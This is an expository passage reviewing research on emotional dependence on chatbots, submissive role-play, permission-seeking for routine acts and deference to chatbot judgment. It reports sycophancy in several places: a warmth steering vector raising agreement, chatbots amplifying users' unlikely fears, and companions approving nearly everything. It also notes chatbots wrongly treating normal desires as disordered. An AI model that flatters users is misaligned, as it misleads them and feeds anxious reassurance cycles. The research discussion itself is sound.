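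A person can freely choose a life with few free choices, and the freedom of the first choice doesn't carry over to the rest. This objection to consensual submission is true, but it applies equally to monks and soldiers. Most people accept the decision to become one if the person understood what they were joining and has some way of leaving. Consensual submission should be judged by the same standard. With a chatbot, however, there is no partner who watches for trouble and can be held responsible, so the user's ability to leave matters much more.

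### Telling play from real submission

Three signs would help show that role-play has become real. They are a proposal based on the arguments above, and nobody has tested them on chatbot users.

One warning sign is that obedience spreads to money, health or relationships. An adult who lets "Master" choose their film for the evening has lost nothing, unlike one who stops taking a prescribed medicine on "Master's" orders or drops a friend "Master" dislikes. Financial domination is harder to judge because spending money is the game, so it makes more sense to ask whether the person keeps to a budget they set beforehand. Someone who stops at his limit of $100 a month is still playing, but someone who borrows to meet the next demand probably isn't.

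Another sign is that the user can't step out of the role. People who are playing can correct the chatbot's mistakes, change a rule, turn down an order or take a week off. They can do this without announcing it, and can care about a story without being controlled by it. In one group of Claude conversations, users wrote long role-plays about characters in crisis while keeping control as authors. Two of them briefly disclosed real distress or used the story to work through trauma, but doing so isn't submission to the chatbot.

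The last sign is distress at refusal, whether the chatbot refuses to play or the user refuses to obey. Most of the Character.AI users who ran into filters sounded frustrated or bored, and some looked for ways around them, much as people do when a game is broken. Panic or lying awake feeling guilty about disobeying would be more worrying. But this sign is weak on its own, because people also grieve when an update takes away a companion that never gave them orders.

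Suppose two people each write "I am useless without you, Master" to a chatbot every night. One is an accountant who closes her laptop at eleven and ignores the chatbot's advice about her pension because she can see that it is wrong. The other has cancelled an operation on the chatbot's instructions and can't bring himself to tell it that he is having second thoughts. A classifier that reads only the nightly line would score them the same. They differ mainly in whether they can disagree with the chatbot, which is probably the most useful of the three signs.

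A chatbot can also do harm by intervening when nothing is wrong. Gizmodo's *Meta's New AI Dating Coach Will Kink Shame You* quotes a warning that people exploring their sexuality can come to harm if a chatbot's first response is to treat normal desires as dangerous or disordered. The accountant doesn't need an intervention. If she ever wondered whether the role-play had become a problem, she could disobey a small order and see whether it spoiled her evening.

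## Emotional dependence: what it is and what produces it

A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot only if they need it to manage their feelings. A lorry driver who talks to one for three hours a day because his cab is quiet is a frequent user. If he enjoys the conversations, he likes the chatbot, and if he would miss this particular one and refuse a substitute, he may well be attached to it. Being unable to settle after a bad day when the service is down, or no longer ringing the brother he used to talk to, could be signs that he is dependent on it.

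Behavioural addiction is different again. The World Health Organization recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder, in which people lose control over the activity, put it ahead of the rest of their lives and carry on despite the harm. The driver could need his chatbot every evening and still stop after half an hour, which would be dependence without addiction. Someone else might be unable to stop using a chatbot that does nothing for their feelings. Researchers can't distinguish these people by asking about hours of use.

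### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers use these terms loosely, so the term a study uses is a poor guide to what it measured. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Most were presented as studies of "dependence", but some defined it as addiction, others as overreliance or compulsive use, and several never defined it. In 2025, one study described AI dependency as a now recognised form of behavioural addiction, while another described dependence as generally milder than addiction. One study of "reliance" was about emotional bonds, and one of "problematic use" was about academic cheating.

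Dagnino and colleagues therefore regrouped the studies by what their questions measured. Compulsive use was associated with depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Cognitive reliance, or handing one's thinking over to AI, was associated with academic stress and trust in AI, and there were signs that people's own skills declined. Emotional dependence was associated with loneliness, anxious attachment and a tendency to see AI as human-like. Most of the studies questioned people only once, so they describe what dependent people tend to be like but provide little evidence of what made them dependent. Over half of the studies used students.

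The scale that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used comes from research on relationships between people. Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues published it in 2022 to measure affective dependence, an excessive need for another person. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied its craving section to ChatGPT. That section measures, from 1 to 5, how upset people are when separated from the chatbot and how much they feel they need it.

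That measures distress, but not whether the chatbot has replaced other support. Fang and colleagues measured contact with other people separately. They also used a scale of problematic use, which covers excessive and compulsive use with harmful results and is closer to addiction. A scale borrowed from human relationships can also mislead, because a person who says they need ChatGPT may mean they need it to finish work on time.

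Other researchers have written their own questions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measures what it calls separation distress by asking people each week whether they agree with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This is a reasonable measure of missing something, but people can miss something, such as a holiday, without needing it to cope. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) defines emotional dependence as reliance that brings emotional disruption or reduced control, which includes some of what others would call addiction.

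### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person got one of three versions of ChatGPT and one of three tasks, making nine combinations. One version used text, one used a neutral voice, and one used a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Depending on their task, people discussed a set personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), a set impersonal topic (such as how historical events shaped modern technology), or whatever they liked.

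All nine groups used a chatbot, so the trial can compare ways of using ChatGPT but can't show the effect of using it compared with not using it. In the March 2025 version of the paper, participants overall became very slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) makes the same criticism.

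In a revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report that neither the assigned chatbot version nor the assigned task had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot for longer did worse on all four. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so this result is a correlation. Someone having a bad month may well talk for longer, and so may someone who was already becoming dependent.

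The trial also involved little dependence and little use. Participants' emotional dependence averaged 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. This was the first measurement, so the baseline would have included any dependence that developed within days. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28. The Replika and ChatGPT users in Manoli and colleagues' survey all spent more than three hours a week with their chatbots, or about 26 minutes a day, so the trial's heaviest user would have been among the lightest in that survey.

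A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at people who used ChatGPT far more. The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. They compared a random sample of ChatGPT voice mode users with "power users", who had ranked among its top 1,000 users by number of messages on at least one day. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality.

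These differences were small, and most people in both groups did not see ChatGPT as a friend. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that even among the heavy users, only a small group had emotionally expressive conversations most of the time. This is good evidence that heavy use and emotional dependence are different, although they overlap.

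It also helps explain why a trial might find no effect. If 1 person in 100 is prone to becoming dependent on a chatbot, a trial of 981 people would include about ten of them, or roughly one in each of the nine groups. Even a large effect on those ten would barely change the average.

### Whether impersonal use creates more dependence

The March 2025 version had a surprising result: among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day, those assigned impersonal topics (such as remote work) became more emotionally dependent than those who chose their own. People assigned personal topics were less dependent than those who chose their own, though slightly lonelier. OpenAI reported in its announcement that non-personal conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy usage".

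There are good reasons to doubt it. The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned topics. The earlier analysis also adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day, which the topics had influenced. People who chose their own topics talked for about a minute longer. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create a difference between groups that were otherwise alike. Someone who willingly spends 20 minutes a day on assigned questions about the history of technology is also probably unusual to begin with.

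The scale may also be part of the reason. Someone who relies on ChatGPT for explanations could truthfully report needing it and being annoyed to lose it, which would raise their score even if they don't use it to manage their feelings.

A real effect is still possible, because practical use can turn into emotional use. Many of the romances described earlier began with job applications or shared writing. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon project that is using court documents and simulated conversations to study how this happens. The project has no results yet.

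Kirk and colleagues' trial is a better test because it also assigned people to emotional or impersonal topics, and they reported the opposite result. Averaged over the four weeks, people who discussed their emotions and personal lives scored 8.6 points higher out of 100 for reliance than people who debated British policy. The gap widened from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the last. The reliance measure combines wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice or information, and a chat about one's career produces more advice to act on than a debate about taxes. Kirk and colleagues reported increases in reliance, self-disclosure and feeling understood, but not in separation distress. Neither trial gives much reason to think that impersonal conversations make people more emotionally dependent than personal ones.

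### Turning a chatbot's warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when a chatbot behaves as though it wants a relationship. They changed the model's internal workings rather than instructing it to be warm or cold, because users can often get a chatbot to ignore its instructions.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation before it chooses the next word. Kirk and colleagues took Llama 3.1, a freely available model from Meta, and searched for a list of numbers to add at one of its middle layers. They used nearly 16,000 training examples, each of which paired a friendly, relationship-seeking reply with a detached one. They adjusted the list until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the detached ones more likely. The result is called a steering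 vector, and it works like a dial:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

When λ is 0, the model behaves normally. At +1 it jokes, describes feelings and experiences of its own, and shows an interest in the user as a friend would. At −1 it is formal and impersonal. In simulated conversations at slightly stronger settings, asking the model to change its manner had very little effect, but it had a large effect on models that were given only written instructions.

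In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, at one of five settings from −1 to +1. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

People initially found the warm, relationship-seeking versions more engaging, by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. But separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose during the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Those who had used the warm versions were also keener to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points.

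The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation than the cold versions did, but this advantage faded. After four weeks, users of the warm and cold versions did not differ detectably in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and well-being, or in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small differences. People who had discussed emotional topics had very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

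Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting without liking, a pattern psychologists have studied in addiction, where people pursue something more even as they enjoy it less. The trial is strong evidence that a warmer manner makes people want more of a chatbot without improving their lives. But everyone in it had a chatbot, so it doesn't show that chatbots in general bring no benefit. The comparison with the single-session group is only weak evidence on that question, because the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

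It is also weaker evidence about dependence. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of "dependency formation" because their separation distress rose while their liking fell. The warm versions added about 4 such people per 100, and warm versions combined with emotional topics added about 9. But a participant could meet this definition by becoming slightly sadder at the end of each week and slightly more bored during it. Kirk and colleagues did not check whether participants could calm themselves without the chatbot or had lost control of how much they used it.

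The results also differ from drug addiction, in which a larger dose usually deepens dependence. Distress and the wish for future companionship peaked at a moderate setting of 0.5, and people reacted against the warmest version. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a setting of about 0.3, already fairly close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues think displacement may be a better description than addiction, meaning that the chatbot takes up time that would otherwise go to something more useful.

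The vector affected sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37 per cent at a setting of −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of settings, but its friendlier versions would still have been more inclined to agree with people, so the trial can't show whether people missed the chatbot's warmth or its agreement.

### Loneliness as a cause and as a result

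Lonely people might turn to chatbots, chatbots might make people lonelier, or both. Researchers have a better chance of telling which if they survey the same people several times. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) repeatedly surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Social use of chatbots included asking for advice about life decisions as well as seeking company.

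The researchers found some evidence that social use of chatbots and emotional isolation each predict the other. When people's social use of chatbots rose, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later. Feeling isolated also predicted more use, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't significantly reduce their sense of connection.

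Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Their evidence of harm also comes from a single question about isolation. And a separate event, such as the breakdown of a marriage, could lead someone first to confide in a chatbot and later to feel alone.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and reports that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't fully make up for not knowing how the others fared. Two surveys also can't establish whether contact with people fell before well-being did.

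*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students in China three times. Students who felt more supported by chatbots later reported more anxiety about social interaction, and that anxiety predicted loneliness. Between the second and third surveys, however, feeling supported by a chatbot also directly predicted less loneliness. The researchers tried a stricter model that separates changes in a person from lasting differences between people, but they couldn't get it to work. The results may therefore be partly due to anxious students liking chatbots.

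Chen and colleagues surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou in spring 2026, of whom 168 used AI for companionship. These users scored 1.2 points lower than non-users on a three-question loneliness scale, after allowing for differences such as health and household. The gap was widest among people with the fewest friends and relatives to turn to. But among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent were lonelier, even compared with others who used AI equally often.

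Both results could be true. A widow who chats to an AI at breakfast may feel less lonely, while a neighbour who can't manage without it may be very lonely. The survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't show whether dependence causes loneliness or the reverse. It also can't show that using AI reduces loneliness, because people who take up a new technology in their seventies may have been less lonely from the start.

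The evidence about teenagers is more detailed, but it is weaker evidence about causes. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had labelled as probably written by people aged 13 to 17. The posters described comfort, chances to explore who they were, and practice for real relationships. They also described dependence, withdrawal from friends and trouble at school. They could feel guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards the chatbot even when they knew it was artificial.

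Nobody verified the writers' ages. The researchers also searched for words about attachment, distress and overuse, and instructed the model that extracted quotations to prioritize dependence and difficulty stopping. The posts therefore can't show how common these problems are among teenagers. They also can't establish whether loneliness came before or after chatbot use, because each writer tells the story once, from memory, and often in the middle of a crisis.

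### What happens when people stop

Taking chatbots away from people who already use them avoids some of these difficulties. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026 and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 assistants.

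The people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended. This is the best evidence so far that using AI can add to loneliness. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, but even this kind of use can replace contact with people. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, and those small requests may have done them good.

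The effect was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used it. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have influenced how they described their social lives. More people also dropped out of the one-day group, 26 per cent against 14 per cent, although Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this.

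The trial was also, in effect, a test of withdrawal. If many participants had depended on ChatGPT to manage their feelings, two weeks without it should have made them feel worse, but their emotional state did not change significantly. This suggests that dependence is uncommon among ordinary users. It is almost no evidence about people who are already dependent, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone who couldn't face two weeks without their chatbot would have declined.

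### The proposed cycle

Many researchers suspect that dependence on chatbots reinforces itself. A person who feels lonely or upset talks to a chatbot, feels better, and so returns to it the next time. They then spend less time with people and get out of practice at the awkward parts of friendship, such as disagreeing or asking for help. This makes people harder to turn to and the chatbot more appealing. According to PhillyVoice, Stanford researchers compare AI companionship to junk food because it satisfies briefly and can leave people with fewer real contacts.

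The table shows how well the evidence supports each step.

| Step | Main evidence | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Distress leads people to a chatbot | Folk and Dunn's repeated surveys | None |
| The chatbot brings relief | De Freitas's experiments; mood ratings in Kirk and colleagues' trial | Good, but only for short periods |
| Relief brings people back | Wish for future companionship in Kirk and colleagues' trial | Partial |
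| Using it reduces contact with people | Zhao and colleagues' trial | Good, but mostly for practical use |
| Less contact means less practice | Surveys of students; teenagers' posts | None |
| Lost practice brings more distress | Surveys of students | None |

Fairly strong evidence suggests that talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness in the short term. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article for a wellness app, describes a week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues that 922 people completed. Those who talked to a chatbot for about 15 minutes were less lonely afterwards than a control group on four of the seven days. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than the chatbot's capability did.

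Relief of this kind may not reduce loneliness over time. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes another experiment, in which nearly 300 first-term university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a highly supportive AI companion, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* notes that the chatbot seemed to ease negative mood, and that the study doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks more isolated people might benefit more from a chatbot than students, who have plenty of chances to meet others.

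It is not certain that feeling relief after a conversation makes people return to a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues showed that a warmer chatbot made people want more AI companionship, but they measured intentions, and the warm versions could have appealed to people for reasons other than relief. A direct test would vary how much better people feel after a conversation and then record how soon they come back on their own.

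The experiments also involved different people. De Freitas studied brief relief from loneliness, while Zhao and colleagues mostly studied people who used ChatGPT for work. No experiment has followed the same lonely people through the whole cycle, so the people who get the most relief from a chatbot may not be the ones who withdraw from their friends.

The weakest step is the loss of practice, though it is plausible, particularly for teenagers, who are still learning how to argue with a friend and make up afterwards. Practising with a chatbot can also help. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have, and half of them prepared for it with AI. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. A shy teenager who uses a chatbot this way will get more practice with people than one who tells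 it everything to avoid talking to a friend, even if they spend the same number of hours on it.

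## Asking permission for routine acts

Some people consult a chatbot before they shower, eat or send a text. Sharma and colleagues found examples among the 3,850 Claude conversations they rated as showing moderate or severe reliance, about 1 in 390 of their sample. Nearly all the users in these conversations consulted Claude intensively, and many did so compulsively. Only a "smaller but notable" proportion, which the researchers don't quantify, asked permission for routine activities.

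### What people ask

In one severe group, users said things like "should I shower or eat first" and "tell me what to do" before almost everything they did. The conversations ran from 40 to more than 300 exchanges and covered work, children and legal problems as well as washing and meals. One illustrative line is "my brain cannot hold structure alone." These users worried about message limits and kept coming back after saying they would manage by themselves. Some dismissed therapy or their families as no help, and some avoided other support even though Claude recommended it.

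Users in one group rated moderate asked mainly about their health. They asked "can I eat this" or what to take that morning, often several times a day and at odd hours. Some sent photographs or live readings of their vital signs. Most still had a doctor or other professional but put off asking them because Claude answered at once. Users in another moderate group asked "are you sure?" after a clear answer, promised "just one more question", and then asked again.

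Elsewhere in the data, some anxious users kept asking "should I message?", while others asked "should I send this" before nearly every text to someone they were attracted to. Claude had written many of those texts, so these users had handed over the wording as well as the decision to send.

A question that sounds like a request for permission can be a request for information. Someone with a nut allergy who asks "can I eat this?" needs to know whether the food is safe. They are asking permission if they already know it is safe and want approval anyway.

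Most people in the 3,850 conversations had some human support, and Claude filled the gaps. About a quarter had what Sharma and colleagues call collapsed support, meaning other people were absent, estranged or rejected. A smaller share had robust support. These figures cover everyone with moderate or severe reliance, not just those who asked permission. Like the breakdown of roles, they are rough because they rest on summaries of whole groups of conversations. Someone asking about lunch has little reason to mention a sister, and could easily be mistaken for a person with no support.

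### Four reasons for the same question

Four people might type "Can I have lunch now?" for different reasons. One is playing servant to a chatbot he calls "Master", and asking is part of the role, as it was for the Claude users who asked a supposed deity "may I sleep now". Another is afraid the food will make her ill. A third has been meaning to eat for two hours but can't get himself to start. The fourth already has the chatbot open and finds it quicker to ask than to check her calendar.

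The table sets out how they might differ. These are predictions from the four motives, and nobody has tested them on chatbot users.

| Motive | After a clear "yes" | If the chatbot replies "that's up to you" | If the service is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience within a role | Eats, and would have obeyed a "no" | Asks for an order | Waits, or drops the role |
| Anxious reassurance-seeking | Feels relief, then asks again | Rephrases the question | Asks a relative or searches online |
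| Difficulty starting or ordering tasks | Eats, then asks what comes next | Stays stuck | Stays stuck, unless a list or timer helps |
| Convenience | Eats | Decides | Decides |

The most useful evidence is probably what happens after the person gets a clear answer, but a single transcript often doesn't include it. Researchers could ask people why they asked permission, though someone may have more than one reason or may not know.

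Using a chatbot for convenience can look alarming when all the questions are listed together. In December 2025, The Atlantic's *The People Outsourcing Their Thinking to AI* described Tim Metz, a 44-year-old content marketer who used AI for up to eight hours a day. He photographed fruit in the shop to ask whether it was ripe. When he worried that a large tree might fall on his house, Claude suggested sleeping elsewhere, and he took his family to a friend's for the night. Some branches fell, but the tree stayed up. Leaving was a reasonable precaution, but Metz said he would never have done it without Claude, so here he was getting more than convenience.

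James Bedford, a university educator, told The Atlantic that when he saw an AirPod stuck between train seats, his first instinct was to ask ChatGPT how to get it out. He gave up AI for a month, enjoyed thinking for himself, and then went straight back to using it. This sounds more like a habit than a need. Ines Lee, an economist, said that at times she couldn't begin meaningful work without consulting AI first. Journalists look for striking cases, so these cases aren't evidence of how common such behavior is.

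### How reassurance keeps a doubt alive

Clinicians have studied the anxious motive for decades. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), people have distressing unwanted thoughts and perform compulsions to relieve the distress. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, reports that 2.3 per cent of Americans have OCD at some point in their lives.

A man with OCD might doubt that his chicken is cooked. He asks his wife, who says it is, and he feels better. A few minutes later he wonders whether she looked properly, so he asks again. Because asking brought relief, he is more likely to ask next time. He has also lost the chance to eat the chicken without asking and find out that he could bear the doubt.

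In exposure and response prevention, the main psychological treatment for OCD, patients face what they fear and hold back from the compulsion. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains that patients learn from the gap between the disaster they predicted and what actually happened. Reassurance can end the uncertainty before they notice that gap.

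Health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness, works in a similar way. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* compared patients with the two conditions, and both groups described seeking reassurance as a hard-to-resist reaction to frightening thoughts or sensations. In some cases, seeking reassurance also passed responsibility to somebody else. This may be why people so often phrase the question as a request for permission. If Claude says the chicken is safe and the man falls ill, he can feel that the mistake was Claude's.

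Asking a chatbot "can I eat this?" once is ordinary. *When COVID-19 strikes mental health* cites a definition of excessive reassurance-seeking as repeatedly requesting safety information one has already received. By that definition, asking "are you sure?" after a clear answer is a much better sign of the problem than the first question.

Zaboski and colleagues argue that chatbots could feed this cycle more easily than relatives do. A chatbot answers at once, and users can rephrase a question until the answer fits their exact fear. A sycophantic chatbot may treat an unlikely danger as a serious possibility because the user does. The man's wife will eventually get tired of the question, and a therapist can teach her not to answer it, but a chatbot doesn't reliably detect that its reassurance is part of the disorder. This is plausible, but Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has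 yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot interferes with what patients learn.

Some people with OCD use chatbots this way. Barkhuff analysed 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI, and 31 described compulsions involving AI, such as seeking reassurance, confessing or having it make decisions. One person started by using ChatGPT for homework and ended up asking it what to wear and eat. Another found ChatGPT harder to stop using than Google because it addressed their specific worry. Barkhuff searched for posts that mentioned AI and was the only person coding them, so the counts don't show how common this is among people with OCD. The posts also don't establish that chatbots made anyone's OCD worse, though one writer suspected they had.

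The evidence on health anxiety is just as incomplete. Cyberchondria is researchers' established term for excessive online health searching that goes with rising anxiety. Its correlation with health anxiety is 0.63 across pooled studies, according to *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety*. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* argues that chatbots could plausibly contribute to cyberchondria but that direct evidence is lacking.

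A Polish survey, *Generative AI use before medical visits*, found that people who trusted AI more reported a smaller rise in anxiety (a correlation of −0.54). Perhaps they found its answers calming, or anxious people decided afterwards that the answers were unreliable. Neither explanation would count against the cycle, in which relief comes first and trouble later. Researchers would have to survey the same people again after a few weeks to detect any later trouble.

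*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) covers a longer period, but for only one person. Its writer used ChatGPT during panic attacks over three years and found that an answer could be reassuring and still leave them wanting to check again. The writer also recalls gradually moving from searches about serious illness to recognising familiar symptoms more calmly and getting on with the day, though they may have improved without ChatGPT. The writer proposes judging such conversations by "closure", meaning whether they help a person stop checking.

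Pointing out the cycle doesn't necessarily break it. In the group of users who kept asking Claude "are you sure?", Claude frequently told them they were seeking reassurance or compared their behaviour to OCD. Users often agreed ("I know I'm asking again") and carried on. Claude also answered their questions consistently, so many of them probably received the warning and the reassurance together. The data can't show how often naming the pattern works, because people who stopped when Claude named it would have had shorter conversations, which the classifier was less likely to flag.

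### Questions that other people don't see

When people take their questions to a chatbot instead, family and friends may think the problem has gone away. One of Barkhuff's posters had stopped pestering friends and suspected they took this as a sign of improvement. Another said that without ChatGPT they would be asking their parents all the time.

Parents of teenagers may miss a good deal too. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to code 1,489 posts from teenagers' forums on Reddit and 139 from parenting forums, nearly all about young people and AI companions. Emotional support and advice was the most common use in the teenagers' posts, at 31 per cent, but appeared in only 19 per cent of the parents' posts. Parents wrote most about romantic and sexual use (36 per cent, against 25 per cent for teenagers). Berkane and colleagues suggest that parents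 notice late nights and explicit messages, whereas a request for advice looks like any other conversation. A question about whether to eat lunch would be even easier to overlook.

These are shares of posts, not of families, and parents tend to post when something has gone wrong. Some were writing about much younger children. Permission-seeking hardly comes up, although one teenager described a peer who let Character.AI make daily decisions. Another teenager believed a chatbot when it predicted they would miss a goal, because it "knows better than I do".

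One parent asked why a child would bring anything to a parent who might refuse when a companion chatbot never will. If a chatbot approves nearly everything, its permission is almost no evidence that an act is a good idea, whether the user is a child or an adult. With a child, it may also undercut the parents, because a ten-year-old doesn't get to decide their own bedtime.

### When prompting makes daily life possible

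Despite the concerns above, asking a chatbot whether to shower or eat first can be reasonable, most clearly for someone who otherwise wouldn't manage either. One example would be a woman with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who lives alone. She knows she has to wash, eat, take her tablets and leave by half past eight. Each task is easy, but she struggles to keep the order in mind and get started, and on many mornings she used to be still sitting on her bed at nine.

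Now she asks a chatbot what to do first, and it tells her to shower. Afterward she types "done" and gets the next step. She has kept her job for a year and has enough energy in the evening to see friends. She could fairly say, "My brain cannot hold structure alone," and losing the service would upset her. A classifier could easily rate her reliance as severe, even though she is living much more of the life she wants.

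Other people could have equally good reasons to ask. An autistic man might need a new sequence of steps when a cancelled train upsets his routine, and someone with depression might not have the energy for every small choice. Some direct evidence exists for ADHD, though it concerns work.

*Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (2026) evaluated Tether 2.0, an assistant that turns programming tasks into checklists and summarises recent activity so people can pick up where they left off. The evaluation supported using it to start tasks, break them down and feel less overwhelmed. Some parents in Berkane and colleagues' data also reported benefits for children with ADHD or autism, but in conversation rather than in daily routines.

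If a printed list works for the woman, it is a safer choice than the chatbot, since no company can change it overnight. But a list can't rearrange her morning when the boiler breaks. One could object that she should learn to do without the chatbot, though people don't usually expect someone with poor eyesight to learn to do without glasses.

Zaboski and colleagues propose four criteria for telling a useful aid from reassurance in people being treated for OCD and related conditions. A useful aid stops when the task is done rather than when an answer feels right, leaves the feared uncertainty in place, builds a skill the person can use without the chatbot, and follows a plan agreed with the clinician. They give the most weight to the first criterion, and the woman does well on it because her questions end when she leaves the house.

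She may be carrying little of the skill over, since she still needs the prompts after a year. That would be worrying in a patient whose treatment is meant to end the need for reassurance. It matters much less with ADHD, which often lasts for life. Depression, however, often lifts, and someone who has recovered but still can't get dressed without instructions may have lost some confidence or skill.

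When a difficulty is lasting, it makes more sense to ask who sets the goals for the day. The woman has chosen to keep her job, and the chatbot puts her own plan in order. She would start to lose her independence if she also asked it whether to go to work, whether she was allowed to be tired and whether to answer a friend, and then did whatever it said. As argued earlier, a chatbot that directs people should leave them more able to manage. Hers meets that standard as long as managing with an aid counts, which it should.

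Her main weakness is that she relies on one company's product. She could write down her usual morning routine or ask a friend to ring her at eight, then try a day without the chatbot before an outage forces her to.

The same person can use a chatbot both for repeated reassurance and for help with starting tasks. Suppose she asks it eleven times a night whether she turned off the hob. Zaboski and colleagues suggest limiting such questions in steps. She would first ask once, with no follow-ups, then make small decisions before consulting the chatbot, and later make them without it. Nobody has yet evaluated this approach with chatbots. Zaboski and colleagues also warn that a blunt ban could take away help with starting tasks or writing emails. She could work on the hob questions and still let the chatbot tell her to shower first.

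## Treating the chatbot's judgment as better than one's own

The woman who asks a chatbot whether to shower first doesn't have to believe that it judges better than she does. Some users do believe this, and a few say so outright, though rarely on Claude. The reasoning behind the belief is sound on many subjects, which makes it hard to see where it fails. It goes roughly like this:

1. The chatbot is right more often than I am.
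2. I should follow whoever is right more often.
3. So I should follow the chatbot.

Someone can accept that a chatbot's judgment is better than their own without being servile, since they would follow it to get things right and not because they rank below it.

### The philosophical case for following a better judge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known defence of this kind of reasoning. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that authorities earn their position by helping people do what they already have reason to do.

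Owens's *What Is the Problem with Authority?* summarises Raz's main test of authority, the normal justification thesis, as the idea that letting someone else decide makes you more likely to do what you already ought to do. A guide passes this test if a hiker who wants to reach a hut before dark is more likely to get there by doing what the guide says than by reading the map herself.

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied Raz's account to belief. Baril's review of the book sets out several of the conditions. When I believe something on authority, the fact that the authority believes it replaces my other reasons rather than adding to them, which Zagzebski calls preemption. I would also have believed the opposite if the authority had. I am justified if I conscientiously judge that a belief I get this way will survive my later reflection better than one I work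 out alone. Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so being a machine doesn't disqualify a chatbot.

Neither account supports following a chatbot about everything. Raz also had an "independence condition", which *The Service Conception* explains. It requires that, on the matter at hand, acting on the right reasons be better than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse might not meet that condition, even if a matchmaker would choose well.

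Zagzebski adds that when we believe something because somebody told us, we need to trust their sincerity as well as their accuracy. A chatbot may have no beliefs to be sincere about. But if its training has made it agree with users more than the evidence warrants, its statements are unreliable in much the same way as a flatterer's.

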